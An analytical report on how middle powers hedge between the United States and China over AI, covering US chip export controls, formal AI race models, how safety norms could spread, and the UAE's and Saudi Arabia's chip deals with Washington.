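# Middle-Power Hedging Between the United States and China on AI: Effects on the Race and on Safety Norms

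## Who hedges, between what, and why it matters for AI

Middle-power hedging on AI means that governments outside the United States and China keep useful ties with both over AI technology, as insurance against losing access to either. In the simplest case, a government buys American chips, the most advanced on sale, for a national data centre and runs a Chinese model on them. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can download and run them. Little in such a model ties it to Chinese chips, so it runs easily on American ones.

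Governments also hedge through diplomacy. Pax Silica is the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both within a few weeks. Some states have plainly picked a side, so a former Kazakh diplomat overstated the case by saying "Everyone is hedging" in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report on the two blocs. The number of hedgers also depends a good deal on how one defines hedging.

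### Middle powers and hedging

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that some define it by wealth and arms, others by conduct in multilateral bodies or by how a state describes itself. Writers on AI often mean the advanced economies other than the United States and China; AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada. Schwab and colleagues dropped the requirement of an advanced economy because it excluded countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) but whose market, regional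 influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how companies deploy those models.

In the context of hedging, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough money, technology, energy, minerals or diplomatic standing to bargain with both over AI. The definition includes energy and minerals because some states, such as Kazakhstan, bargain mainly with minerals and cheap electricity. The drawback of such a wide definition is that it groups South Korea, a leading maker of the memory chips that AI processors need, with countries that have far less to withhold.

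The study of foreign policy borrowed the term "hedging" from finance and farming, where it means making a second transaction that pays off if the first goes wrong. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (Kuik and Rozman, 2015) defines hedging by three elements: a state takes no side between the rivals, adopts measures that counteract one another, and uses them to preserve its gains and keep a fallback. Some measures seek returns from a power while relations are good. Others limit the damage if relations sour, and these tend to displease that same power. According to Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, hardly any government admits to hedging, because doing so would signal distrust. Officials prefer words such as "neutral" or "multi-aligned", so observers have to infer the strategy from what states do.

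Lim and Cooper (2015) argue in *Reassessing hedging* that definitions of this kind are far too broad, because a state that trades with everyone and offends nobody has given nothing up. They reserve the term for signals that make a state's security alignment ambiguous and therefore force a trade-off between autonomy and the benefits of alignment. Few Asian states hedge by this definition.

The disagreement affects which countries researchers count as hedging. In *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, Haacke found at least four meanings of the term in the literature and compared the resulting lists of hedging states. Lim and Cooper named Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while another pair of scholars named Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Singapore was the only country that scholars consistently counted in the more recent assessments. Haacke proposes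 limiting hedging to the management of risks, meaning things that might go wrong, and treating balancing as the response to a threat that a government already acknowledges.

Hedging over AI means keeping useful ties with two rival powers, and avoiding commitments that would rule one out, as insurance against either. It most resembles the energy-security version in Haacke's survey, in which an importer forgoes some profit to guard against a disruption of supply. Lim and Cooper's objection still applies, though, because diversifying does not always involve a risk. A ministry that downloads a free Chinese model risks nothing if its American supplier does not mind. A government that stays in WAICO after the US State Department has warned Pax Silica members against competing initiatives is taking a risk, so its conduct is much better evidence of a strategy.

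*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by the think tank Chatham House, distinguishes hedging, which it describes as using AI capabilities from different countries, from aligning with one of the two superpowers. Japan comes close to aligning with the United States. It joined Pax Silica before the European Union did, and its industrial AI venture Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, all subject to US jurisdiction.

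Balancing goes further than alignment, because the state sides with one power against the other. Kuik classes Australia's defence policy as balancing against China. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) proposed something similar for AI, in which the United States would bring Australia and Britain in as frontier AI partners through AUKUS, their existing security pact, while keeping American and allied computing power away from China. Non-alignment, like hedging, means taking no side, but it lacks the offsetting moves. A country that joined neither bloc and bought whatever was cheapest, with no second supplier lined up, would be non-aligned but not hedging. Kazakhstan's double membership is hedging, because each tie offsets the other.

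### The four layers

A state can lean one way on hardware and the other way on software, so it helps to take the technology in layers.

| Layer | What the United States supplies | What China supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most advanced AI processors, from Nvidia and AMD, with export rules attached | Processors from Huawei and others, with heavy state investment in domestic chipmaking |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, finance and large building partnerships | Cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, investment, and Chinese AI firms as paying tenants |
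| Models | The most capable models, mostly closed and reached over the internet | Open-weight models near the frontier, at very low cost |
| Standards | Pax Silica and its terms for trusted partners | WAICO and a voice in the rules it drafts |

Hedging protects middle powers best at the model layer. A foreign government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as Washington in effect did to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but nobody can recall weights that a ministry already stores on its own disks. Brookings therefore recommends open-weight models to middle powers as a fallback. However, a downloaded model becomes outdated and still needs chips to run.

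A second supplier is much harder to find for chips. Egan wrote in 2025 that China had put close to $100 billion into chipmaking through one state fund, but said only that this could eventually produce a viable supply chain outside American control. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips has therefore hedged against losing American models, but hardly at all against losing American hardware. Brookings notes that the US industry also relies on lithography systems, materials and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which gives those suppliers leverage that countries that only buy chips lack.

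Standards differ from the other layers because a government joins an institution rather than buying a product, and the institution can set conditions on what else its members do. Access to chips can also come with an exclusivity condition, which requires the recipient to limit its dealings with the other power. A state's choice at one layer may then determine its choices at another.

### Who holds the models and the compute

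South Korea's science ministry, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Brookings, which reports the figures, adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Schwab and colleagues used a stricter threshold from a Californian law, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put the two boundary cases they single out, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, below that threshold.

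Compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, is harder to divide up because companies rarely publish how many chips they own, but spending gives an indirect measure. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Union aims to put about €30 billion of public and private money into up to seven large AI computing centres, which it calls gigafactories. That total is roughly a twentieth of what the five companies are expected to spend in one year. Private AI investment in 2025 was a reported $12.4 billion in China and nearly $286 billion in the United States, but the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

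These sums show who pays for the machines, not where they are located. American companies build abroad, so a country can host a great deal of compute that it does not control.

A country far behind the frontier can still use AI. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If that trend holds, matching today's models in two years would take an eighth of the compute, while a new frontier model would take more than ever. A middle power with a modest data centre can therefore run good models, and if the weights are open it doesn't have to train them. It still depends on the United States and China for the next frontier models.

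### American chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are government rules that forbid sending a technology to a given country or user, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the ones that matter most to hedging states. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later, it extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under US arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records. It also brought many more destinations under the chip rules, including Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies. The rules also began to require a licence for firms with a Chinese parent, wherever they took delivery.

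In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. Close allies could import computing power almost freely, arms-embargoed countries could import almost none, and most others faced caps. The rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Egan thought the episode still had an effect, because it showed other nations that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute. This may have given their governments a lasting reason to hedge.

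Eighteen months of uncertainty followed because the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books without a replacement. In June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described enforcement as confused. By then, BIS (2026) had clarified in guidance that the licence requirement for companies with headquarters or a parent in China predated the rule and still applied.

Most of the uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds controls on countries from which BIS considers chips likely to be diverted to China, and on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rules now in force, including earlier ones, are as follows.

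| Where advanced US chips are going | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| China | A licence, on terms that BIS eased in January 2026 for some chips |
| A company with a Chinese parent, in any country | A licence |
| A data centre in any country that supplies "significant" compute to such companies | A licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, except for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting rules |
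| Countries on BIS's older control lists, including Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies | A licence, with some exceptions |
| Most other countries | No licence on grounds of destination alone |

The data-centre control is new. Until now, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in a third country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small cluster by 2026 standards. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, but the requirement exempts the recommendation systems that online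 shops and social media companies run.

This control depends on who receives the compute. It does not cover a ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model for its own purposes, because the ministry supplies nothing to a Chinese company. But BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says the possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Those penalties would apply to the whole country, including buyers who had followed the rules.

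Sales to China itself have become somewhat easier. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips must pass independent testing in the United States before they leave, and the easier review covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports of the same chips to China from third countries, so the states in between are in effect denied a trade that Washington allows from its own territory.

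### Why hedging matters for the race and for safety

The United States and China both treat third countries as part of their contest. Egan's strategy for Washington includes drawing "swing states" closer through technology partnerships, on the theory that whoever deploys the most compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing needs third countries for a coalition of its own, which gives those countries some power.

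It is unclear how much hedging governments can do about AI safety. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, including the European Union, only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. These governments cannot compel the companies that build frontier models, but some have working relations with both Washington and Beijing, which could.

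Hedging raises two questions. The first is whether it slows or speeds the race by easing or increasing the pressure on the United States and China to develop AI faster, and to spend less on safety, for fear that the other will get ahead. The second is whether a state with ties to both can get Washington and Beijing to accept the same safety norm, meaning a shared expectation about how developers and governments should test, secure, report or restrain dangerous AI.

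## How hedging could slow the race, speed it up, or spread safety rules

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the basic model for studying AI races. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, equally bad for every team.

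A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to end in disaster. The model's predictions are equilibria, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone.

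Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts second place, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking, so the leader goes no higher. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. If enmity falls by half, it can take every precaution and still win.

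Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability, or nobody's. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Enmity raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too. Knowledge also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The remaining factor, µ, is how much skill matters. When µ is low, a team can win by cutting corners, and as it approaches 0, the teams take no precautions.

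This model has no hedging state. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later two-player model, lists smaller sovereign states among its omissions. Any claim about hedging is therefore an inference from the quantities a third country could change.

### What a hedging state can change

A third country can affect the gap between the rivals, the total amount of compute, the value of winning, and what each side knows about the other. In an invented example of the effect on the gap, the leader has 10 units of compute, its rival has 4, and a hedging state adds 2 in data centres that one or both of them can use.

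| Who gets the 2 units | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting point) | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 34% |
| The leader | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 21% |
| Half each | 11 | 5 | 2.2 | 43% |
| The rival | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 63% |

The last column applies the formula Δ/e, assuming that the two sides are bitter enemies, know each other's strength, and gain 0.5 in capability from each doubling of compute. The percentages are only illustrative, but their order would be the same if a doubling added somewhat more or less. Total compute is 16 units in all three cases, yet the ratio ranges from 3.0 down to 1.7. Even an equal split helps the rival more and so raises the risk, because one unit adds a tenth to the leader's stock but a quarter to the rival's.

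The first model implies that a third country does best to back the leader, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its model, safety advances at a fixed speed, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety. Compute for the leader pushes the frontier further out, while compute for the rival doesn't move it until the rival overtakes the leader. If both sides develop AI as fast as they can, a 12-to-4 split of compute is the safest in the first model and the most dangerous in the second.

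Fudenberg and Koh find that two competitors race when the risk of disaster is low and can hold each other back when it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself. Their paper is about companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the value of winning matters most. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level. Both pause if losing control would do enough harm. In a third situation, each would pause if it could trust the other to do so, and in a fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Lowering the winner's advantage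 from 1, where the winner takes all, to 0.7 makes a mutual pause stable at a lower level of harm from catastrophe.

But closing the gap can sometimes reduce risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, but that catching up can reduce the shared risk if the laggard is very hostile and already close behind. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only when the gap is intermediate. A hedging state trying to make the race safer would need to know which of these situations it was in, and it probably wouldn't know.

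The models also disagree about how knowledge of a rival affects the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before the other side responds. Their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use knowledge only to see whom they have to outrun, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model each side keeps watching and can react. A third country that helped each power see what the other was doing would therefore do more good once both had some reason to hold back.

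### How hedging could speed up the race

One argument is that hedging speeds up the race because the two powers bid for the hedger. It assumes that both want third countries on their side, that each wants them more because the other might get them, and that both bid with things that speed up AI, such as chips, data centres and cheap models. There is good evidence for the first assumption. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop in June 2026, describes middle powers as increasingly crucial partners and customers. It also says the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads, which is a reason for it to offer more, and sooner.

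The assumption about what the two powers bid with is weaker. While advanced chips are scarce, each chip sold to a foreign ministry is one fewer for American laboratories to train on, so bidding redistributes compute without adding to it. Bidding speeds up frontier AI development only where the hedging country supplies something the powers are short of, such as electricity, building sites, money or memory chips.

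Hedging could also give Chinese developers access to export-controlled compute. If a state buys American chips and keeps Chinese business partners, Chinese developers can rent the chips there or divert them, and regulators cannot track every chip. That access would narrow the gap between the United States and China towards the near-parity at which Roussel and colleagues expect both to race.

Whether the gap narrows depends on how much leaks. If the hedger's 2 units in the example would otherwise have served the leader, more than two-sevenths of them (about 29 percent) would have to reach the rival before the ratio fell below the original 2.5. With a smaller leak, the leader ends up further ahead than if the hedger had built nothing. But if the hedger's chips do nothing for the leader, every leaked unit narrows the gap.

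A third argument concerns domestic politics. If foreign customers can switch to the other side's AI, companies can tell legislators that safety rules lose them sales, and legislators may believe them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the race. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The US House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it never became law.

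Abiri objects that leads in AI are too brief to justify the sacrifice, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good objection to the policy, but legislators can still speed up a race by acting on a mistaken belief. A stronger objection is that the officials and companies Abiri quotes mostly warn of China overtaking the United States, which they could do even if no country hedged. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, and cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to American sources. Hedging did not create that story, though it may give the people who tell it another argument.

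### How hedging could slow the race

If enough countries keep a second supplier, neither power can lock the other out of the world market. The loser keeps some customers, which makes winning less valuable and losing less damaging. In the models, a smaller advantage from winning and lower enmity both favour restraint.

The weakness of this argument is that much of the winner's advantage is military, and customers can't change that by buying from both sides. Competition can also be more intense without lock-in, because if buyers can leave for a better model next month, both sides have to keep releasing better models. That pressure is weaker where buyers settle for a model that is good enough, as many users of cheap open-weight models do.

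Shared dependence could also slow the race. American and Chinese developers both rely on inputs from third countries, and a conflict that cut those supplies would hurt both. Brookings makes a narrower argument, that the mutual dependence between the United States and its suppliers in Europe, Japan and South Korea is a reason for restraint on all sides. But two powers that fear war may still train models as fast as they can. Dependence also gives each of them a reason to replace its suppliers, and it can create a flashpoint. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

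The most direct argument that hedging could slow the race is that hedgers can demand restraint in return for cooperation. For this to work, a hedger must have something both powers want, prefer to use its leverage on safety, and be able to tell whether they have complied. Some states meet the first condition, but the other two are harder to meet. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. A government that agrees with them will ask for better access to frontier AI before it asks for slower development.

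The risk of retaliation is a further deterrent. Brookings expects that even a careful joint effort by middle powers to build their own capacity could lead the United States to threaten licence conditions on chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security ties. Compliance is also a problem because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities are what make restraint hard to sustain.

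Demands for restraint may now meet less resistance. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace frontier development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists then urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. A foreign government asking for the same thing would have American allies, though President Trump has played down calls for a slowdown.

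### Military advantage or markets

How much each of these arguments matters depends on what the two powers are racing for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses for safety while the other continues becomes less secure, so each chooses less safety than would be best for both. Fudenberg and Koh instead model companies whose profits rise with their own capability and fall, more slowly, with their rival's. This is equivalent to a ψ below 1, so both companies gain when they advance equally.

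In the compute example, with compute as a proxy for capability, each side would gain 2 if it got the hedger's units and lose 2ψ if they went to its rival. When only the difference between the two sides counts, as in a purely military contest, ψ is 1 and the total stake is 4. In a market where ψ is 0.5, the stake is 3. Military rivals therefore have more reason to bid, and they will bid to deny each other the compute as well as to use it. An equal split improves each side's position by 1 − ψ, so a hedger can benefit both sides only when ψ is below 1. The improvement is half a unit in the market and zero in the military contest.

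According to AI Frontiers, third countries' options depend on how Washington and Beijing treat AI. If the two powers expect AI to decide wars, they will guard it closely, and third countries will have to pick a patron. If they want to sell AI as others sell oil, a country with a steady source of revenue can buy from both. They could also combine the two approaches by selling access in exchange for loyalty, as the United States did under the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. The two powers could also diverge, with the United States restricting access to its best models while China gives away slightly weaker ones. A hedger would then have to choose between a costly place at the frontier and cheap technology some months behind it.

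In late 2026 the contest looks most like the hybrid. Rendall and colleagues take the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. At the same time, a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August warned against initiatives that compete with Pax Silica, which would make loyalty a condition of partnership. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

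Hedging seems more likely to speed up a military race than to slow it, because the two powers bid higher, leaks matter more and neither power will give up security to win customers. In a market race the effect could go either way, but hedgers have more room to set terms because neither seller wants to lose them.

### How a safety norm could travel

A hedging state might influence the rules of the race more than its speed. The usual account of how international norms spread comes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, "norm entrepreneurs", people or organisations with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a few governments to adopt a rule. Once roughly a third of states have adopted it, the rest begin to follow, largely because they want other states to see them as legitimate. Eventually people take the rule for granted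 and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that the early adopters must include the critical states, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Canada and a coalition of campaigners got a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most countries joined it. The United States, China and Russia never did, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because many other countries had been laying mines. Almost all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so both are critical states for a norm on frontier AI, and other countries' support could not make up for the absence of either.

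Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) describes what he calls localisation, in which local officials and thinkers reshape a foreign idea until it fits beliefs they already hold. South-East Asian governments accepted cooperative security because it suited their habit of informal consultation. They rejected a mild form of intervention in one another's affairs because it clashed with their rule against interference. A state that understands both Washington and Beijing could reshape an AI safety norm for each of them. The danger is that each would then accept a different version under the same name, with no shared obligation.

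*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI. Tran's "technological swing states" have real technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on anyone. Tran argues that outsiders cannot check AI models directly, because even developers only partly understand them and companies and governments have reasons to keep them secret. Outsiders therefore come to rely on certificates, audits and disclosure. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, so a third state that both trust could certify these and translate between the two countries.

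Tran describes three hedging strategies. A state can delay commitments to keep its options open, align with different partners on different tasks, or recast the debate in terms both sides can accept. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India.

The gap in this theory is that a broker able to certify may have nothing to certify, because neither the United States nor China has to let a third state inspect its best models. None of Tran's three case studies includes such an inspection, and the clearest concession they record, a set of US waivers for Korean chip plants in China, concerned trade. Tran also declines to offer a full causal theory and says that the outcomes need not reflect deliberate strategy. The account is therefore better at explaining why a broker might be useful than at showing that one has worked.

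### The case against relying on middle powers

In January 2026, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates keep trying to use these countries to influence American and Chinese developers, and that this doesn't work. The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt, and its enforcement has slipped repeatedly. Whenever a rule becomes a burden, a developer can ask the US government to intervene. The United Nations has no power over a major state that objects. Leicht thinks rules of this kind once spread because mid-level officials settled them before politicians noticed, and that AI now gets too much attention for that to happen.

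Leicht discusses one proposal that addresses the problem directly, a paper by Conjecture and ControlAI. As he describes it, middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to win safety concessions. He argues that the plan could not be reversed once it began, and that any member of the group would benefit from deserting it. He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it leads Americans to see safety as a foreign imposition and governments elsewhere to see safety advocates as careless of the national interest. He would rather safety advocates worked on defences against misuse and on economic disruption, which he thinks middle powers can do something about. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he adds that the countries that will never have frontier AI should worry most.

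Leicht's argument is strongest against coercion and weaker against brokerage, where the third state helps two governments reach an agreement that each already half wants. He also allows that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although using it would be economically suicidal, and that middle powers might regain influence over AI development from a position of strength. They might reach that position by building frontier models together, but in a June 2026 interview with Reed, a podcast host, Leicht judged that this probably won't happen. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a joint project would usually make the race more dangerous by adding a team.

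Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, partly to test Leicht's argument, and looked at four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas and eleven have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one provision in each area. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions on uses outnumber prohibitions on capabilities by nearly four to one, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm occurs. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

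This largely supports Leicht's doubts about leverage. The rules apply mostly to the companies and agencies that use AI, and a developer in California or Hangzhou can ignore most of them. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties to restrain frontier laboratories but can set up what such treaties would need, such as testing bodies and channels for reporting incidents.

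They also report a disagreement over whether domestic rules affect what companies do abroad. A company can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to customers whose governments require them, in which case the rule would have no effect elsewhere. But some researchers argue that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will follow them worldwide. The survey cannot settle this because it records what governments have written, not what developers have done.

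### Three tests for the cases

To claim that a hedging state has carried a safety norm between the United States and China, one has to show three things.

1. Both sides accepted the same obligation. The text must be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. A declaration in favour of "safe and trustworthy AI" fails, because each side can sign it and go on as before. So does a pair of localised versions that require different things.
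2. The hedger was the channel. The two governments also talk directly, meet at the United Nations and respond to their own scientists and companies. Hosting a meeting is weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if the hedger drafted the text, carried proposals between the two sides or ran the tests that both relied on.
3. Conduct changed. A developer or government must have done something costly that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release, admitting an inspector or reporting an incident to the other side. A new law or institute counts only if it leads to an act of this kind.

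## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips in exchange for distance from China

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) used to buy AI technology from both the United States and China, but its main AI company, G42, gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. G42 is a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Saudi Arabia later struck a similar bargain through its own state-backed company, Humain, but has received less from Washington in return.

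### G42's break with China

In November 2023, Gordon (2023) described G42 as a partner of Microsoft and OpenAI that also had many business relationships in China. Its suppliers included Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company under US sanctions, and the Biden administration was pressing it to cut those ties. According to Middle East Eye's summary of a later Financial Times report, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. This may have been one reason for the pressure, though the Washington think tank FDD (2025) cautions that G42's involvement remains unconfirmed.

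G42 gave way within weeks. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers, explaining, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023).

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. According to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*, the deal required G42 to divest from China, remove Chinese equipment from its systems and accept limits on the AI technology Microsoft shared with it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 moved its AI applications to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had consulted closely with the US and UAE governments. Two months later, the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

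### The Abu Dhabi campus and its chips

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will start with a 1 gigawatt (GW) data centre and eventually reach 5 GW, the largest capacity outside the United States. G42 builds the campus, and American companies help to operate it. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, a project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The New Arab reported that the partners promised to bring the first 200 megawatts (MW) online in 2026.

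The original agreement envisaged sales of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Middle East Eye reported that 400,000 of these would go to sites run by American companies and 100,000 to G42, but the first export licence reportedly included none for G42. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This was about two years after G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers.

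Even then, the chips arrived slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of American policy, found that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026. American companies were further ahead. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

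Construction also ran late. In December 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported steady progress towards that date. By September 2026, G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, was promising completion in the fourth quarter. On December 8, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna had completed two buildings for the first 200 MW. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) said Khazna had announced the completion of the main construction stages. Neither description means that 200 MW of chips were working.

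| | Announced | Licensed, built or delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, of which 1 GW is the first project | Two buildings for 200 MW |
| Chips for G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 licensed in November 2025, with a first batch delivered by July 2026; no licence needed since then |
| Chips for Humain | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 licensed in November 2025, with some delivered that December |

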